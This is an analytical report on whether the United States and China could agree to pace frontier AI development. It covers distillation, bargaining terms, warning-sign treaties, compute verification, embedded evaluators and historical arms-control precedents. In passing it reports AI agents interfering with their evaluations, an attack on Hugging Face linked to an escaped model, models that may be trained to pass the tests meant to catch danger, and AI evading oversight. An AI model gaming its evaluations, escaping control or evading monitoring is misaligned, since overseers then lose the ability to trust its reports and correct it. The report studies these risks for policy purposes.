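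The two countries are also arguing about distillation. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The more Chinese developers rely on distillation, the more a slowdown in America would also slow China.

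Estimates of the gap vary with what people measure. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best American models available to the public. This may understate the American lead, since American companies have stronger models they have not released. Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Amodei says the overall American lead is seldom more than six to twelve months.

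Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. No treaty could take back the copies already downloaded, so a limit signed next year would have to apply to later models.

### Why China might refuse to stop in second place

The Townhall column recalls a conversation in a Beijing conference room, where the columnist pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The reply was, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This expresses an understandable worry that America might use an agreement to manage a rival's decline, though one remark does not amount to a policy.

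Suppose that the United States is six months ahead when the two countries sign.

| Terms | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | The gap stays for as long as the deal lasts |
| Both continue at half speed | The gap in capability stays, and China needs twelve months instead of six to reach America's present level |
| Both may rise to America's present level | The lead disappears in six months, or somewhat longer if China has less to copy |
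| Both may rise to a higher ceiling | America gets there first, waits, and then loses its lead |

The first two options preserve China's disadvantage, despite looking even-handed, and the second prolongs it. Beijing could reasonably refuse both. The last two give China a chance to catch up, which Trump has ruled out. Greater fear of AI would help the parties agree, because a government that expects a race to end in disaster should care less about who is ahead when it stops. Without that fear, someone has to offer compensation or make refusal more painful.

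### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Goldstein and Salib would threaten China with "throttling" to make refusing more painful. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, can be read as describing the bargain, in which Washington gives up throttling in exchange for pacing.

The threat of American restrictions could persuade China to sign a deal, but only if complying would spare it those restrictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values a continued race at 35 and mutual pacing at 30, so it races. If restrictions would take 10 from the value China gets, and Washington would lift or withhold them only in return for a deal, racing is worth 25 and pacing is still worth 30, so China should sign. If the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, racing is worth 25 and pacing 20, so China still races.

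The current restrictions will stop giving Beijing a reason to negotiate if it concludes that they are permanent. Bessent spoke in November of having the proper restrictions in place and did not offer to relax them in return for anything.

The main objection to the proposal is that pressure may make China more independent instead of more willing to agree. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators say further curbs will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency, and the weak demand for H200s fits that prediction. A threat against trade in general would be harder to ignore, but it would also hurt the country making it. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. China can also retaliate, as it did after the United States raised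 tariffs in 2025. Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and supplies still had not returned to normal by September 2026.

Goldstein and Salib's idea therefore seems strongest if it is limited to chips and rented computing power and Washington uses it soon. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, America has leverage for some of those years. Each new restriction imposed without an offer uses up some of that leverage and gives Chinese companies another reason to do without American technology.

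### A pact without trust

Wagman assumes that the two governments will never trust each other and will not agree on privacy, censorship, military use or the values AI should serve. She thinks they only need to agree on preventing catastrophe. Neither government gains from losing control of AI that can copy itself, speed up the development of its successors, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological or cyber disaster.

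She would not try to negotiate how fast AI should move. The parties would instead agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development work must slow down or pause when the signs appear. Her candidates include:

- AI rapidly taking over more of the work of AI research
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- a sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
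- unusual increases in the use of compute
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing

A treaty has to halt development before a model reaches the dangerous capability, because it may be too late to stop a model that can already evade control. Wagman has chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. She says perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side does better by complying.

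Conditional promises are a good way to get round disagreement about probabilities. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and one that puts it at 40 percent could both promise to slow AI development if models began to sabotage their tests. The more sceptical government wouldn't expect to have to slow down, because it doesn't expect models to do this.

Agreement becomes harder when a sign does appear, and one may have appeared already. OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their evaluation in July, and METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Somebody would have to decide whether that was enough to apply the brake. The sceptical government would by then find its promise burdensome, and could argue that the threshold had not been met. The parties would then be disagreeing about measurements rather than about the danger itself,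 though measurements are at least easier to check than beliefs.

The brake would also affect the two countries unequally. The United States, as the leader, would normally reach a warning sign first. If only the country that showed the sign had to slow down, the United States would have to wait while China caught up. If both had to slow down, China would be stuck in second place. A compromise might let China continue until it reached the same level, after which both would wait for better safeguards, but Beijing has more reason than Washington to like that arrangement.

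The most serious objection is that most of Wagman's warning signs appear inside companies. Outsiders may notice a huge new data centre, but they cannot easily see how much research an AI system is doing or whether it has tried to manipulate a test. Embedded evaluators could see these things, but Wagman points out that they solve the problem inside a company, not between rival states.

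## Whether a secret advance would be detected in time

A government that suspects a rival of cheating needs evidence while it can still act. In Gan's model, it has less time each month as chips accumulate. The activity the parties have limited determines what inspectors would have to look for.

Verifying a ban on large training runs requires proof that none has taken place. Training a frontier model takes many chips running for weeks, so each side would have to know where nearly all of the other's chips were and be confident that they were being used for something else.

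If the parties allow a training run on agreed terms, inspectors at least know which building to visit. They would check that the run used no more compute than its owner declared and followed approved methods, and that the model they test afterwards is the one the run produced.

A rule against using AI to build its successor is much harder to check, because the same model on the same chips can write code for an online shop or improve a training method. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read what staff asked the model to do and find out how the company used the answers.

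Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list 37 tools for this kind of check. They assume the cheat is a state willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection, and they want the checks to make a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long, so that a three-month run would last more than 25 years. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, although most of the tools need years of research first. Until the technology is ready, inspectors with enough access could do much of the work in person, which makes the problem mainly political. Scher later co-wrote the draft treaty for a halt, so he has a reason to be optimistic, but he and Thiergart are frank about what doesn't work yet.

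### Counting the chips

The simplest method is a register in which each government lists the data centres that hold AI chips and who owns the chips. Inspectors visit to count a random sample of the chips, and cameras make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready in under a year. It would show how much computing power a country has and where, but very little about how its companies build their models.

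Existing chips are the weak point in detection. There were millions of them by 2024, and as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. New chips are easier to track because fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced ones.

A very low limit on training runs requires a more accurate chip count than a high one, because a small number of missing chips could exceed it quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the research group's findings, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it develops with Google in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If 0.1 percent of that computing power went missing, the missing chips, running at half their theoretical speed, could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. A run a hundred times larger would take them about 19 months.

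Servers around the world could also estimate each chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. This would reveal less than a visit does, but it works only if each chip can keep a digital key secret from a state that physically holds the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough, and they expect new ones to take at least two years. A separate processor in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design.

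### Checking what the chips did

A company could carry out a banned run inside a data centre it has declared, so knowing where the chips are is not enough. The run would also be too small a share of the company's spending to stand out in its accounts. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s would cost around $560,000, while Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

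The most direct check is for the data centre to log every job and for inspectors to rerun some of them and compare the results. If the log accounts for almost all of the chips' time, too little remains for a secret run. But rerunning a job requires the company's code and data, which it wants to hide from rivals. The reruns would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted to keep them secret, and nobody has built one.

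Some checks would reveal less confidential information. Inspectors could measure how much power the chips use, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would catch a state trying to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection can carry text to customers, but it is too slow for training a large model across many groups, because the groups would have to exchange numbers constantly. Companies could limit connections this way with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code.

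However, the method does nothing to stop AI from building its successor, because a group of chips that can run the AI for customers can also run it for the company's own researchers.

The special processors could also save snapshots of a chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared job. One version might take less than two years to design and test. Some Nvidia chips can already run code in a protected area, so inspectors could test a finished model without being able to copy it, though those protections may not withstand a determined state.

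Better training methods weaken all of these checks. If developers learn to spread one training run across many small sites, inspectors must watch small data centres as well as huge ones.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Governments can already watch one another without permission by recruiting informants, intercepting communications and looking for unusual demand on the electricity grid. Big projects are hard to hide, and even a private group like Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if a treaty limited only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. They would not rely on it to find smaller sites, which are easy to hide among ordinary computers.

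Interviews and whistleblowers can help detect violations of almost any limit, including a rule about successors, because an engineer knows what the AI was for. Both methods are available now and have long been used in other fields. But an interview can expose anything the engineer knows, and a government can frighten or punish people who talk. Whistleblowers may also take months to decide whether to come forward. If AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

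### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. American regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question staff. Regulators can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, a power that no evaluator at an AI company has. Even so, the Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had spotted serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

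Six independent evaluators from METR began work at Anthropic in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can make them remove sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

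The main reason to put evaluators inside AI companies is that companies use models long before releasing them, and may never release some of them. A foreign government that tested only the public versions would underestimate what a developer could do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but it is right about the timing.

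Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave outside evaluators at METR access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But participation was voluntary, and none of the four developers was Chinese.

Good access does not guarantee a clear answer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, but METR thought the sample size and the wording of the questions meant the results provided almost no evidence about overall risk. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

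By November METR had seen a great deal of private data, yet its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could conclude only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Finding that a threshold has "plausibly" been crossed is good enough for science, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a nuclear power of breaking a treaty.

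Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of verification and auditing has got ahead of the science. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A company may also have trained its model, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the tests meant to reveal the danger. These problems matter less for some limits, such as a requirement to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, which an evaluator could confirm without a science of alignment.

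Evaluators also need enough staff and computing power, and companies have to act on the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that without these conditions the arrangement "may not amount to much".

### What evaluators could tell a foreign government

An evaluator at Anthropic could tell Beijing that the company had kept to a waiting period, or that an attack by an escaped model looked like an accident, but it would struggle to show Beijing why it believed so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company said the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which is also a good reason to keep it from China.

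METR was free to publish its main conclusions about the risk and to disclose how much they depended on material Anthropic had removed. Most auditors can say less in public. Still, Chinese officials would have to trust the judgement of six people from an American nonprofit, and METR says much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

They might also doubt METR's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR has accepted free access and computing credits from AI companies, and belongs to a consortium run by an American government agency. These ties don't suggest that METR's findings are wrong, but Washington would probably not accept a report on DeepSeek from a Beijing institute with similar connections.

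Evaluators can report only on the places they are allowed to see. Six people at Anthropic know nothing about a secret military laboratory, and a state that wanted to cheat would have strong reason to put its project in one.

An evaluator that knows several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for spies. METR (2026) reported two security incidents this year. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near misses.

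### Why proof can be dangerous

Most methods that would let a rival see more would also give it something it could use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their view, fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors. States often refuse inspections because inspectors may also see where the country is vulnerable.

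Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman work this out for one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watcher relies only on its own intelligence, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

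Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher spots a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal creates for both sides, G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if the deal collapsed, and k is what the programme costs. The factor δ is the weight both sides put on the next period compared with this one. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

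With invented values of δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, the detection rate has to rise steeply as secret programmes become more likely to succeed:

| Chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 78% |
| Above about 35% | No rate is high enough |

In the last row even certain detection fails, because the programme is too likely to succeed before anyone can respond.

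Admitting inspectors helps by raising τ, but it may also increase what the inspecting side could gain from an attack. If that gain exceeds the value of the deal, the inspecting side breaks the deal.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments suspicious and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself,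 and accepted inspections only where they would reveal little.

A government that publishes its evidence of cheating may reveal how it got the evidence, which could make the next violation harder to catch.

The theory explains these cases well, but its model makes detection simpler than it would be for AI. In the model, a watcher never receives a false alarm, and everyone learns immediately when a secret programme succeeds. In practice, METR's evidence was ambiguous even with the company's cooperation, and a state that secretly trained a much better AI system could choose not to disclose it.

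### Whether AI makes the trade-off worse

The risk that inspections will leak secrets is much greater for AI research methods than for missiles, because counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build one. An inspector who sees how a company trains its best model may be able to explain the method to engineers at home, which would give a rival the advantage that the treaty was supposed to control. A rule about successor models would require inspectors to look at this kind of work.

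AI is also useful to almost everyone. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. Inspectors looking for a banned training run would have to visit data centres that also serve banks and hospitals, and whose owners have secrets to protect.

For chips, the trade-off looks milder than it was for many weapons. Chips are physical objects made by a few companies. Counting them reveals how much computing power a country has, which its rivals can already partly estimate, but not the methods that make a model good. Limits on the connections between chips would also keep a company's code private. Inspectors would learn the exact locations of data centres, which would help a country planning sabotage, though the locations of the biggest ones are hardly secret.

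Caps on large training runs, then, are the limits that resemble those on warships. They are easier to verify than a limit on recursive self-improvement.

Better technology might eventually ease the trade-off. Scher and Thiergart mention an AI system trusted by both sides that could examine a rival's model and report only whether it complied. The two governments would first have to agree on who would build and train this system, and they would need to be sure it was not deceiving them both.

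Verification is not the only obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before the details of enforcement matter. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful that good verification methods could encourage governments to negotiate. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, but only by carefully balancing openness and secrecy. Verification methods and willingness to negotiate probably help each other a little, since a government that knows it can check a cap on chips has one less excuse for refusing to discuss it.

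### Why limits on compute age

Even a perfectly verified cap on compute gradually stops working, because the same level of performance keeps getting cheaper.

Estimates of how fast the cost falls vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to use language models, cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year and another of only about 3-fold a year on a difficult mathematics exam. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, which is within the first estimate's range, a task that costs a dollar today would cost about 8 cents in a year and just over half a cent in two.

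All these figures are about the cost of using a model, which falls partly because chips get cheaper, whereas the draft treaty limits the calculations that go into training one. The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for training is a threefold fall each year. The two rates matter for different limits:

| Time since the limit was set | Fall in training compute needed | Assumed fall in cost of use |
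|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 13-fold |
| 3 years | 27-fold | about 2,200-fold |

The draft treaty has its first full review after three years. By then, at these rates, a training run at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began, or nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The draft bans research to prevent this. A halt would probably slow the trend anyway, since developers of small models often learn from larger ones.

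Without a halt, new capabilities quickly reach ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best downloadable models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Once a capability has spread that far, counting the chips in data centres can no longer contain it.

A cap on training also does not cover gains from how developers use a model afterwards. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal declared computing power could still differ greatly in how many AI research agents they could run on it.

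### Keeping thresholds up to date

A treaty body would have to lower its compute limit by about a quarter every three months to hold capability steady while training efficiency improves threefold a year. If it took six months to notice an improvement and agree on a change, it would need to start with the limit at a little under 60% of the level it considered dangerous. Somebody would need the authority to act that fast, but under the draft treaty either the United States or China could let an emergency change lapse after thirty days.

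Each cut to the limit would also mean more inspections, because smaller clusters would become large enough to exceed it. And the parties would have to decide what to do about models trained legally under the old limit.

The treaty body would also need to know how efficient the best methods had become. Companies and governments would have reason not to tell it, because a rival might copy the method and the news would lower everyone's limit, including their own. The body could instead test models and set limits by capability. This would catch improvements from any source, but it would depend on the immature science that worries Cotra.

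Either way, it would have to examine the strongest models that exist, including those companies keep for their own use. If it tested only released models, it would be basing its limits on AI that developers had already surpassed.

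## Whether rivals have signed limits during earlier races

A treaty body for AI would be new, but rivals have often tried to limit a technology while competing over it. In September President Trump came close to saying that limits on AI should wait until America has won. Seven attempts from the past century help test whether limits have to wait until one side has won.

| Attempt | Was the race still running? | Whom it bound | How the parties checked |
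|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Yes | Five naval powers | No inspections, but ships are hard to hide |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, with one side far ahead | Nobody, because it failed | An international authority would have run the dangerous plants |
| Strategic arms and anti-missile agreements, 1972 | Yes | The United States and the Soviet Union | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | One side had stopped | Member states | No inspections |
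| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, between companies | Member states, which regulated companies | Reports on production and trade, measurements of the air |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The military race was nearly over | Member states, and companies through national laws | Declarations and inspections |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Yes | Nobody yet | Nothing agreed |

### Who disarms first

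In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. Under the plan, inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and wanted to keep its own veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

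The Baruch Plan of 1946 asked the Soviet Union to stop its bomb program while the United States kept its bombs for a time and the knowledge of how to build them permanently. China worries that an AI deal would put it in a similar position. Stalin might have refused any terms, even if the United States had offered to disarm first, because Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

Governments agree less about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons raise this difference. However, the Baruch Plan failed despite the agreement after Hiroshima.

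### Warships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty had a better start because the leading country offered to give something up. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning expensive battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference by offering to scrap thirty of his country's. Five countries signed the treaty less than three months later. For every 5 tons of large warships that the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could have 3, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The countries also agreed not to start any new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

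Before the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Congress did not want to pay for new warships, but everyone knew that America could outbuild its rivals if the talks failed. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain partly because they promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. The treaty therefore combined the kind of threat that Goldstein and Salib recommend with compensation for the country that had to remain behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds the treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on ships nobody had yet built, much as a cap on compute would limit future models.

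The race then moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A conference in 1927 failed to cap their number. Three American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against it, which became public when he sued them for unpaid fees. The conference would probably have failed without him because Britain and the United States disagreed so much, but the companies clearly thought the result was worth paying for. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw from the treaty, which ended two years later.

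The United States and the Soviet Union also signed limits during their nuclear arms race. In May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each of them to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A five-year agreement reached in the same talks froze the number of long-range missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept the smaller number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, which the agreement did not restrict. Both sides then added thousands of warheads without adding launchers.

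Satellites made the deal possible because each side could count the other's silos without asking, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the anti-missile treaty. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, but the treaty survived because one radar was not likely to decide the contest, whereas a secret advance in AI might. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew. Finke quotes President George W. Bush's complaint that it "hinders our government's ability" to protect Americans from terrorists and rogue states.

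These agreements show that rivals can sign limits while they are still competing. They are also better precedents for a cap on one activity than for a halt, because in both cases the rivals kept competing in whatever the treaty did not restrict. A cap on training compute could likewise push AI companies to put more effort into improving algorithms or getting more out of finished models.

### A ban without inspectors

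President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Biopreparat, an organisation that operated from 1973, employed more than 50,000 people and produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of it ready to be loaded on intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only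 when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, followed by Ken Alibek in 1992. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, then admitted the violation.

In this case one rival had stopped racing before the treaty, and it gained very little protection from the other. The case also weakens the argument by Scher and colleagues that a large secret AI programme would be hard to staff. Biopreparat recruited tens of thousands of people, and sixteen years passed before one of its leading scientists defected. A police state can staff such a programme more easily than a democracy, but at least one country in an AI treaty would be a one-party state.

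Governments later tried to add inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the proposed rules, arguing that a country could still hide banned work at undeclared sites. It also worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets. Both objections would come up again over AI.

### How DuPont came to want a treaty

The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent for a race between companies. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the American company DuPont was the largest producer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light.

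DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but it would judge the evidence itself. According to Smith (1998), it led the industry's opposition to further controls from 1975 to 1986 and publicly denied that the science justified them. DuPont (1986) said that substitutes were lacking because neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to commercialise them. This excuse was self-serving but largely correct, since few customers would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. AI developers make much the same argument when they say that slowing down alone would put them at too great a disadvantage.

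DuPont changed sides in 1986. Over the next two years, Smith writes, it lobbied for governments to reach a binding agreement quickly, and then to strengthen it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give three reasons:

- British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which made some action politically likely.
- The United States was threatening to regulate CFCs by itself, which would have hurt DuPont while its foreign rivals carried on. A treaty would restrict them too.
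- CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont hoped to sell.

CFCs also made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so it could afford to lose them.

Twenty-four countries signed in September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. The treaty measures a country's use of each chemical as

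use = weight × (production + imports − exports)

Each chemical's weight reflects how much damage a tonne of it does to ozone. The most common CFCs have a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8, and one chemical used in fire extinguishers has 10. Governments add up the weighted amounts for each group of chemicals and can decide which chemicals to cut first. They then have to make their companies comply.

DuPont was still making CFCs when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In early 1988 three senators asked the company to honour its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Eleven days later a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already fallen over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, said in the Los Angeles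 Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all." In this case governments did not have to wait for the leading company to stop. But DuPont already supported a treaty by the time they signed, and the sudden shock of the ozone hole had helped to build support for one.

### Making it costly to stay outside

The Protocol's original text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, discouraged countries from staying out and selling cheap CFCs to the rest of the world. Each member had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and members would later ban imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

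The formula for calculating a country's use also discouraged sales to countries outside the treaty. If a country made 100 tonnes of an ordinary CFC and exported 20 to another member, only 80 counted against its limit. From 1993, all 100 counted if the 20 went to a non-member.

The treaty also offered rewards. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer ones agreed to create a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI treaty could also combine rewards with penalties, since the draft by Scher and colleagues already denies chips to outsiders. But the Protocol's members could cut off an outsider because they included most of the big producers and buyers. For AI, such threats would work on smaller countries but not on China or the United States, which would have to join for other reasons.

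Falkner (2005) calls the first version of the Montreal Protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and says it became effective through the revisions of 1988 to 1995, when companies that used CFCs grew more important. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, without a new round of ratification. By 1996 rich countries had stopped nearly all production of CFCs, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

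Compliance with the Montreal Protocol is fairly simple to check. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains that governments license imports and exports and report what their companies make. Scientists can also check these reports by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. No similar measurement open to everyone would reveal a secret AI training run.

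The industry benefited from the Protocol. *Du Pont*, a critical study of the company, argued that the Protocol protected chemical companies' profits by letting poorer countries use CFCs until 2010 and by permitting less harmful but still damaging substitutes until 2040. These terms were among the concessions made to get the companies' support. Governments that want AI companies to support a limit may also have to accept some terms that suit the companies, much as Anthropic's critics fear.

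### How chemical companies accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention raised a different problem, because ordinary factories use some of the ingredients of poison gas. One ingredient of mustard gas also goes into ballpoint pen ink. Inspectors would therefore have to enter private plants whose owners had no wish to make weapons but had secrets to protect.

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention asked the chemical industry for help, and American, European, Japanese and Australian companies advised them during the 1980s and took part in trial inspections. The final text sorts chemicals into three lists by risk, so a plant making common industrial chemicals faces lighter checks than one making a nerve agent for research. It protects confidential information and lets a company cover equipment or switch off screens during a challenge inspection, as long as the company makes a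 reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. Evaluators at AI companies could work under similar rules, but covering equipment would protect an AI company less than a chemical company if the evaluators had to understand the method the AI company wanted to keep secret.

Chemical companies had their own reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When the US Senate seemed likely to reject the treaty in 1997, the industry's trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

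Inspection powers do not help if governments are afraid to use them. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can request a challenge inspection of another at short notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and Wasil and colleagues note that only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. Yet no member requested one in the treaty's first quarter of a century. The draft AI treaty would instead require everyone on its council to agree before an inspection could start.

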